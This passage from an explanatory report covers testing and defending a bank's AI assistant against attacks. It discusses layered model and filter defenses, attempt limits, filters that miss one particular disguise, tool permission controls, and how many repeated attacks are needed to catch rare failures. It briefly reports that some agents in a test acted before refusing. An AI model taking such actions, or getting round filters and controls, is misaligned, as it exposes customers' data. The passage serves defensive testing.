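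Layers help because an attacker has to get past all of them at once. Take a model that fails 5% of the time and a filter that stops 90% of its unsafe replies. Together they fail 0.5% of the time. A bank can also limit the number of tries, for example by passing a customer to a member of staff after five suspicious messages. The table shows the chance of at least one unsafe reply if the tries are independent:

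| Defense | 5 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23% | 92% |
| Model and filter | 2.5% | 22% |

In this example, limiting the attacker to five tries protects the bank about as well as adding the filter, and doing both works far better than either alone. A bank can readily set such limits because many of its customers have to log in. But an attacker with many stolen accounts could get around them, and a low limit would annoy honest customers who rephrase a question several times.

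The table probably makes the filter look better than it would be in practice. If the filter is a language model with similar training, a disguise that got past the assistant may get past the filter too. In the worst case, the filter stops 90% of unsafe replies to ordinary attacks but none of the replies to one particular attack, and a persistent attacker only has to find that one. The bank should test the layers together.

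If the assistant can use tools, the bank also needs controls on what the tools may do. Some agents in Arena's test acted before they refused, and a filter on the final reply comes too late to prevent that. The bank can set the account system to release only the logged-in customer's data, however the assistant responds to the attacker.

How many times a bank should repeat each attack depends on how rare a failure it wants to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works with probability $\theta$, it needs about $3/\theta$ runs, so an attack that works 1% of the time takes about 300. Kinsella recommends 20 to 72 tests. With 20, the bank has about a 95% chance of catching an attack that works 14% of the time, and with 72 it has the same chance of catching one that works 4% of the time. An attack that failed all 24 times in the benchmark could still have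 up to about a 12% chance of working on the next try.

Test results also go out of date. TELUS Digital advises testing again after every change to the system prompt, and Kinsella adds that new data sources or tool connections can change an assistant's behavior. A bank that uses a closed model should also test on a regular schedule, because the developer may change the service. TELUS Digital sells software for this, but the argument for repeated testing is arithmetic, and a bank can run a saved set of attacks itself. The bank should add conversations in which the tester responds to refusals, since those changed the order of the models most in Conley and Chang's study. It should also have people check a sample of the verdicts, because a judge's rare mistakes also add up over thousands of replies.
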